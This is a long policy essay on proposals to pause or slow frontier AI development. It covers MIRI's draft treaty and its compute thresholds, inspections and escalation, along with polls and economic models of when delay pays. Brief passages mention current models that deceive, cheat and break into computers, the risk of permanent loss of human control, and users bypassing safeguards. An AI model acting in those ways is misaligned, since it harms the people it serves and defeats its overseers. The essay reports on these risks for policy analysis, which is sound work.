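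Anthropic's position has shifted in the other direction since the summer, though. In June, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, the company said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes one of the company's demanding conditions, that several leading laboratories in several countries take part. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the statement was a genuine call to slow down. By November, Amodei was calling a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. The company could still want the option without wanting to use it now, but it had stopped presenting a general pause as something the world should prepare for.

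His proposed law still includes a kind of pause. If the government could block the training of a model whose safeguards were not ready, development of that model would stop until they were. Anthropic made a very similar promise in 2023 but withdrew it in February 2026 because it did not want to stop alone. The new proposal would be stronger than that promise, which Anthropic could rewrite by itself, because the government would make the decision and every frontier company would have to obey.

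Whether pacing is just a weaker pause therefore depends largely on Congress. A law would put a lasting limit on the speed of development and add the power to halt a dangerous model. Without that law, pacing consists of a 14-day experiment, a postponed training run and promises that each company can interpret for itself. The legislation has some chance of progress because the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions.

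Even the full version would do little about the effects of today's chat assistants, since companies could keep selling them and the extra time is mainly for alignment and security work.

Anthropic's delayed training run is due to begin in January 2027. The company has named the work it wants to finish first, which is more than the 2023 letter's supporters had arranged. If it also publishes the alignment and security standard the new model must meet, and lets its evaluators confirm the result, outsiders can judge whether it used the six weeks well.

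## Proposals to halt frontier development by agreement

On 22 October 2025, public figures including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, also organised this appeal.

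The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. The statement puts the burden of proof on supporters of superintelligence, which would stay forbidden until they had made their case, much as a new medicine does, whereas the 2023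 letter would have let training resume after six months unless somebody intervened. If the supporters never made their case, the statement's proposal would in effect be a ban.

The signatories did not say who would judge the scientific consensus, how anyone would measure public buy-in, or at what point AI development becomes the development of superintelligence. Companies train a series of increasingly capable general models, and they don't have to describe any single training run as developing superintelligence. A company could therefore accept the prohibition and still start work on its next model. In that respect the demand is weaker than the one in 2023, which would have stopped the next model immediately.

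### A draft treaty

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with superintelligence, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt the growth of general AI capability, possibly for decades. The researchers describe its numbers as guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign it.

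The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would track chips and supervise training.

MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
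|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| New model | 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| New model | Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 | Banned, with similar exemptions |

The limit of 10^24 FLOP of training compute is strict. It is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, used three times as much.

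Within 120 days, each country would have to find and register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it into a declared site. Private owners could keep their chips but would have to give inspectors access. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At realistic efficiency, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster just under the limit could train a small model, but training a prohibited one would be impractical.

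Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared sites were doing. With 2025 methods, training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. A data centre with slow connections could therefore run a chat assistant but not train its successor. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to check whether the owner had described it truthfully. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

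Finally, governments would ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

If one country suspected another of cheating, the response would escalate:

1. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
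2. The Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, countries may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved.

The council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each could still watch the other using its own satellites and spies, whistleblower reports and the routine monitoring of declared sites. But if one openly broke the treaty, the other would have to choose between economic pressure and attacking a nuclear power. The formal procedure is much more likely to restrain smaller countries than either of them.

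### What would happen to chat assistants

The draft would let people keep using existing assistants. Companies could change a model's instructions, since the training limits don't cover that, but they could retrain it only modestly and could not replace it with a much more capable one. Models whose weights the public had already downloaded would stay in circulation.

This permission depends on a judgement from August 2025, when MIRI's researchers saw no clear sign that people could use existing models to bring superintelligence much closer. By November 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. According to the draft's own reasoning, once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people use models as well as how companies train them. A treaty signed now might therefore need inspectors to check what customers ask their assistants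 to do, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

The conditions the researchers suggest for ending the halt include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These are more specific than the conditions in the 2025 statement, but someone would still have to decide when each was met.

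### Stopping before the talks begin

MIRI's halt would start with a treaty. The AI Futures Project would have the United States stop first, in a sequence that Lifland set out on 1 December 2026:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. MIRI's treaty is one of two models he suggests.
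3. If the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race regardless, resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI does much of the research. America's lead over China is far shorter than the many years he expects, so a purely domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the work was finished. This argument would be much weaker if alignment needed only one more year.

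Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. Lifland wants America to stop before it has assurance of such a freeze.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at a New York Times conference in November 2026. Narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be exempt. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules but, after companies had blocked them for years, concluded that "a more blunt intervention" was necessary. During the pause, companies could keep selling access to their existing models, make them more reliable, close the loopholes that let users bypass safeguards, and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

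His plan offers the most of the three to people who use chat assistants today, because much of the work would go into products they already have. However, he did not say what would end the pause.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

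### The surveillance objection

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied to Hendrycks on the same panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

A halt would probably need less intrusive monitoring in its first years. Inspectors would concentrate on data centres, and MIRI's limit of 16 chips would exempt almost all private computers. Governments already accept comparable intrusion in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, places two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant.

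The objection becomes stronger as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, inspectors who started by watching clusters of 16 H100s would have to watch clusters of about five after one year, about two after two years, and even single chips after three.

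MIRI's researchers would ban research on algorithms partly to prevent this. But a research ban requires governments to monitor people as well as machines. The draft suggests interviewing AI researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, by MIRI's estimate, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

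MIRI's researchers reply that racing ahead carries a greater risk of tyranny, because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. They address this reply to readers who expect companies to stay in control of superintelligence, though they themselves doubt that companies would.

Scott Alexander, reviewing the 2023 debate in *Pause For Thought*, thought fears of a world dictatorship were misplaced. Treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and he expected public support to vanish once a ban interfered with people's laptops. If he is right, a halt meant to last decades is more likely to collapse than to produce the state Hodak fears.

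### Rivals who carry on

In 2025, MIRI's researchers estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. They concluded that a halt has to cover the whole world.

Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that the least careful researchers would work for laboratories in countries that had not joined, possibly remotely. The draft treaty addresses this by making each country responsible for its own residents' part in banned research, wherever the computers are. It would also cut off AI chip supplies to countries that did not join.

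These measures would help only after a treaty existed. Negotiating START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent talks. If the United States had a lead of 6 to 12 months, it could easily lose it before reaching the third step of Lifland's plan. China would also have a reason to prolong the talks if it kept training during them.

A cruder first agreement could reduce that danger. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 or more H100s, and that governments could find the large ones within days or weeks. The two countries could freeze training at those sites first and negotiate about smaller clusters and research later. But China's government would have to want this, and in September it dismissed even the milder American proposals as fearmongering. The best argument for the United States stopping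 first is that its sacrifice might persuade China, which essays by American executives did not do. Nobody has tested this, and the United States would lose part of its lead if it failed.

### Progress that piles up

Another objection is that a halt delays progress and then releases it all at once. While companies cannot train larger models, chip makers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. Developers can use all of these improvements when the halt ends. Researchers call this an "overhang".

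Suppose that each year companies can afford four times as much computation and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective. After a two-year halt, the first new model could have 4² × 3² = 144 times the effective computation of the last one. Without the halt, companies would have reached roughly the same level at about the same time, but in several smaller steps, and people could have found problems at each step.

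The example probably overstates the jump. Investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could train on them, and researchers would have fewer large models to test their ideas on. Still, Alexander reported the overhang as one of the main reasons even people who feared AI rejected a simple six-month pause.

Hendrycks's proposal is vulnerable to this problem because it would pause only the largest training runs. Companies that kept selling access to existing models would have good reason to buy more chips, which they could later use for training. MIRI's draft is less vulnerable because it bans the relevant research and lets the Executive Council cap chip production. Even so, the world would have far more chips than anyone needs to exceed the limit. The council could deal with this by raising the limit in small steps after the halt. But Belrose predicted pressure to lift a pause, so governments might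 not be that patient.

### Safety research without new models

Belrose also argued that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She thought that work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Another participant, Daniel Filan, replied that some of the early theory had been right, including a rough description of the direction later research took.

Her argument against a halt is weaker now than it was in 2023. During a halt, researchers could still study models that deceive, cheat and break into computers, and Amodei considers today's models a rich source of insight. They could not observe faults that appear only in more capable models, but a halt is meant to prevent people from encountering those faults unprepared.

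The details of the draft treaty could still obstruct safety work. Alignment experiments sometimes require retraining a large model, and any retraining that used more than 10^23 operations would need an exemption. New training methods would also need approval, even those meant to make models more honest. Belrose predicted in 2023 that government review would slow safety research. A treaty could reduce the delay by giving safety laboratories a fast, well-funded route to approval, but the draft contains only a general power to grant exemptions.

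Some people hope that AI will soon do most alignment research, so a short pause would be enough. MIRI's researchers answer that AI may not be able to solve alignment until it is already dangerous. They also doubt that anyone could be confident such a system was trying to help. These objections do not show that the plan would fail, but they are a good reason not to make the length of a halt depend on its success.

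### Too permanent or too weak

Matthew Barnett worried in 2023 that a temporary pause would become permanent. David Manheim, who supported a pause, did not believe that governments would keep a restriction once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant.

The voting rules in MIRI's draft treaty could keep the halt in place after most experts think it safe to resume. The treaty has no end date, and although its members would review it every three years, the Executive Council could amend it only by consensus. This prevents either of the two leading countries from relaxing the rules alone, but it also lets either one block an end to the halt. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

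The same rules do not stop negotiators from weakening a treaty before anyone signs it. Negotiators often leave out what they cannot check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. In an AI treaty, negotiators would probably drop the ban on research first, since a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new idea undetected.

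Dropping the restrictions on algorithm research would weaken much of the rest of a treaty. Algorithms would keep improving, so inspectors would have to search for ever smaller computing clusters, and an overhang would build up, meaning that AI capabilities could jump if the treaty ended. A treaty that limited only large training runs might still be worthwhile for a few years, but governments should not expect it to last for decades.

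### What surveys find

Most Americans support a pause in polls. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, by the polling firm Verasight, covers a temporary pause, and the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports support for an immediate one. Common Dreams describes a Data for Progress poll on Sanders and Casar's plan.

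| Survey | People asked | Proposal in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% for, 16% against, 17% unsure |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for |
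| Data for Progress, autumn 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for |

The proposals differ a great deal but drew similar results, which suggests that many people were expressing general unease rather than choosing a policy. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% also supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both a pause and continued development. Verasight's question mentioned neither China nor any downside of waiting. Data for Progress combined two measures, so its result does not show how many people wanted only one.

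The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 using a tougher method, in which most questions offered a choice between two options, each presented with the strongest objection to it. Voters preferred mandatory safeguards both to a ban and to no regulation. Support for banning a data centre fell by 19 percentage points when the alternative was a data centre with such safeguards. Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question.

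Banning a data centre is different from pausing frontier training, so these figures do not directly contradict the others. They suggest that some supporters of a pause would switch to oversight if they believed it would work. They also show that the 2025 statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" would be hard to apply, since a change of wording can shift the result by almost 20 points.

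## Calculating when a delay is worth its cost

Polls show how many people like the idea of a pause, but not whether a particular pause would do more good than harm. A simple formula can show what that depends on. Suppose a company has a new chat assistant ready, and a government must either let people use it under oversight or hold it back for study. Let:

- b be the benefit people get from each month of use;
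- T be the length of the pause in months;
- p be the chance that the assistant has a serious flaw;
- h be the harm such a flaw does each month;
- D be the months of use before oversight finds and fixes it;
- r be the chance that study during the pause finds it first.

Under oversight alone, the expected harm is p × h × D. A pause gives up b × T in benefits, and if the study misses the flaw, people suffer the same harm later. The pause therefore costs b × T + (1 − r) × p × h × D in total. It is better than oversight only if

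r × p × h × D > b × T.

In other words, the expected harm that the study prevents must exceed the benefit that people lose by waiting.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let b = 10, T = 6, p = 0.2 and D = 3, with benefits and harms in millions of dollars. The costs are then:

| Monthly harm | Oversight alone | Pause that always finds the flaw | Pause that finds it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
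| h = 60 | 36 | 60 | 78 |
| h = 150 | 90 | 60 | 105 |

If the flaw does 60 a month in harm, a six-month pause isn't worth it even with a perfect study, because the pause gives up 60 in benefits to prevent 36 in harm. If the flaw does 150 a month, the pause could prevent up to 90 in harm, so it is worth it only if the study has more than a two-in-three chance of finding the flaw (60 ÷ 90). A study with an even chance would prevent some harm, but too little to justify the pause.

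### How long to keep looking

The formula treats r and T as independent, but a longer study usually finds more flaws. Suppose h is 150 and each month of study has an even chance of finding a flaw that is still hidden. The first month then prevents 45 in expected harm, the second 22.5, the third about 11 and the fourth less than 6. Since each month costs 10, the pause should last three months.

If the monthly chance were 10%, even the first month would prevent just 9, so there should be no pause. If it were 90%, one month would be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found the same pattern in a more elaborate model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch, and the longest delays make sense when progress is in between.

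The six months in the 2023 open letter and the four years in California's toy ban did not come from an estimate of this kind. Pauses can also last longer than planned. The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted 38 months instead of nine, which more than quadrupled b × T.

### Where the disputes fit

Many arguments about pausing are disagreements about one of these quantities. People who fear dilution think r will be low. California, for example, ordered no research on chatbot toys, so r depends on who volunteers to do it.

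People who distrust regulators expect D to be long. FoloToy repaired its teddy bear within weeks of a public test, but Anthropic took about seven months to recognise one of its cybersecurity incidents. If D is seven months instead of three, the cost of oversight in the h = 60 example rises from 36 to 84, and a six-month pause would be worthwhile if the study had at least a 72% chance of finding the flaw.

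Irreversible harm raises h. If a month of use does damage that continues after the repair, h should include all of that later damage.

The size of b depends on what stops. During a training pause, people lose only the extra benefit of the next model, whereas during a service suspension they lose the benefit of the whole product. Italy's suspension, however, caused programmers little measurable disruption.

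The formula also leaves out one of the best arguments for the 2023 letter, that a pause could give people time to build better oversight. In the case with h = 150 and a study that finds half the flaws, the pause costs 60 + 15 = 75 if auditors and regulators also use the six months to cut D from three months to one. That is less than the 90 for the old oversight. But this counts in the pause's favor only if people would not have built the better oversight anyway, and the European Union built its AI Office while chat assistants stayed on sale.

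### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much it is worth preserved. Preserving it for now has an extra value because people may learn something that changes the decision, and they can still develop the land later but can't restore the wilderness once it is developed. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

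Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, or loosely option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment can't be undone and there is a chance to learn, but it doesn't depend on people being especially afraid of risk.

Suppose a school system is deciding whether to adopt an AI tutor that it could never remove. The tutor has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 50 and a 20% chance of doing harm of 150. Adopting it now has an expected value of 40 − 30 = 10, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours going ahead. But if the school system could find out whether the tutor is harmful by waiting a year, at a loss of 10, it could reject a harmful tutor, and waiting would be worth 40 − 10 = 30. If it would learn nothing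 in that year, waiting would be worth 10 − 10 = 0, and it should adopt the tutor at once.

The weak point in the case for delay is the assumption that information arrives while people wait. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares environmental option value with later work on business investment, in which waiting also resolves the uncertainty. A wilderness may well become easier to value as science advances, but people will learn little about how an unused chat assistant affects society unless somebody studies it.

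The choice is rarely all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that some standard conclusions need modifying when people can develop part of the land. A government can likewise allow an assistant in offices but not in primary schools. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance to a patient who dies before a useful medical assistant is available.

### Adopting the technology gradually

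The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman applied similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They assume that a new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but that the new technology may prove disastrous. If it does, some of the industries using it cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, as it might with disinformation, which does more harm when better written.

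Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is disastrous. In their example, the initial chance that it is disastrous is 20%, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

Their main result is that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. Surprisingly, full adoption takes longer when the technology improves faster: about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging and puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it.

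This result holds when a disaster would cost an industry more than the technology produces there. For smaller harms, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The long delays also depend on invented starting conditions. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, and even the safest industries would wait about 18 years at the lower growth rate under the economists' rule. If it started out more than 25% better, those industries would adopt it immediately. ChatGPT's rapid early growth suggests that many people already found it better than what they had.

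Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the most profitable uses can be among the most harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous industries and leaving the others free to use it. California's treatment of toys resembles this policy. The European Union did nearly the opposite when it postponed its rules for high-risk uses while letting those uses continue.

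The model's most important weakness is that people learn at the same rate whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They suggest that later work could study experiments in a few industries.

### Harms that only use reveals

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His model divides time into two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible use that takes place. People therefore learn nothing if AI goes unused and are certain to learn whether it is harmful if it is used fully.

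Suppose full use brings a benefit of 10 per period, a harmful AI does damage of 40 per period, and the chance of harm is 30%. The expected value of the first period is 10 − 12 = −2, so nobody should use the AI if they can't learn from using it. But full use reveals whether the AI is safe. In the second period people keep using it only if it is safe, so the expected value of that period is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Without discounting later benefits, the total is 5, so it is better to accept a small expected loss at first. Adoption is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm, compared with 25% if people couldn't learn from use.

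This assumes that people can stop using the AI. If they cannot, learning has a price, because whatever they adopt in the first period stays. At a 26% chance of harm, for example, the best start is just under half of full use. Gans compares the effect of learning on early adoption in four situations, where an optimist expects AI to do more good than harm:

| | People can stop using AI | People cannot stop |
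|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals the harm | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists faster |
| Laboratory study reveals it | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

Laboratory study works best for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory. Building materials often do, but an assistant in a school is less likely to, because pupils and teachers change their habits in response to it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that people can hardly assess without real use. For these harms, r may be close to zero however long a pause lasts.

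But unlike in Gans's model, use does not produce knowledge by itself. Researchers had learned very little from sales of chatbot toys, for example. In the model, the chance of discovery also rises in step with the amount of use. In practice, a trial with a few thousand people might reveal a common problem almost as reliably as a national launch, though it would miss a rare one.

Gans's advice is more cautious than "adopt faster." In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. He also points out that his model has a single decision-maker, whereas real governments can learn from one another's experience. A ban in one state therefore reduces r less than a worldwide ban would, but no government learns if each waits for another to go first.

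In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning from waiting. They assume that a company knows at least as much as its regulator, and gains more from success or suffers less from failure than the public does. They show that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how much the technology can grow in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. A company that goes slower than the limit does so because it sees a reason for caution, and its slower pace also helps the public.

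This supports pacing more than a fixed-length pause, though it leaves open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in early June 2026, before companies disclosed that summer's break-ins. A good outcome also does not prove the risk was small, since people can take a large risk and be lucky.

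### Rivals who carry on

The formula covers only one assistant. If half of its users move to a rival with the same flaw during a pause, they keep both the benefits and the risks. The pause then removes only about half the benefit and half the harm it otherwise would, so the break-even point hardly changes.

Rivals matter much more when the danger comes from the world's most advanced model, because a company that stops alone does not remove that danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies in this situation. Each keeps going whatever the other does if the risk is low compared with the profits, but if the risk is high, each wants to stop as long as the other does too.

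That second case matches what two industry leaders said in January 2026. Demis Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In the model, if each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, both may race until disaster strikes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that the longer a company can break a pacing agreement before its rival responds, the bigger the lead it gains, and so the more tempting it is to cheat. Embedded evaluators could help with both problems, but only if they report quickly and rivals believe them.

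### Harms that nobody can repair

The formula also fails for a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ends human control, because nobody could find and fix the flaw afterwards. For such a risk, people have to compare the chance of disaster with everything they might gain or lose.

Bostrom makes this calculation for people alive today. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. Launching it immediately would then raise their average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

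These limits leave out future generations, which Bostrom sets aside for later work. He notes his own earlier argument that counting them could justify very long delays. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

How much a delay reduces such a risk depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control. A company could first put all its computing power into safety research. Once it had more chips, it could follow its original development schedule with a smaller share of them and use the rest for more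 safety work.

In this scenario, a delay of at most a year cuts the risk to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both the delay within a year and the monthly risk near 1%.

### Who gains and who loses

Adding up benefits and harms can hide the fact that they fall on different people. When ChatGPT produces a false statement about someone, that person may never have used it, while OpenAI and its customers benefit. A pause also harms some people, including those who would have used the assistant safely.

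*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety work from customers with taking it from research on more capable models. In the same 75% scenario, if customers gave up the equivalent of about two months' service, mostly early on, the risk would fall to 51%. Whether customers would lose less this way than by having the research slowed depends largely on how much of the computing power they get back once the research is finished. If they get little of it, they lose less when the research is slowed.

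Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing each industry's use of the technology by the expected damage that companies there would otherwise ignore. This would give companies a reason to wait where the danger to others is greatest, without a general halt. But a government would need estimates of p and h for every industry to set the tax, and nobody has these yet for chat assistants.
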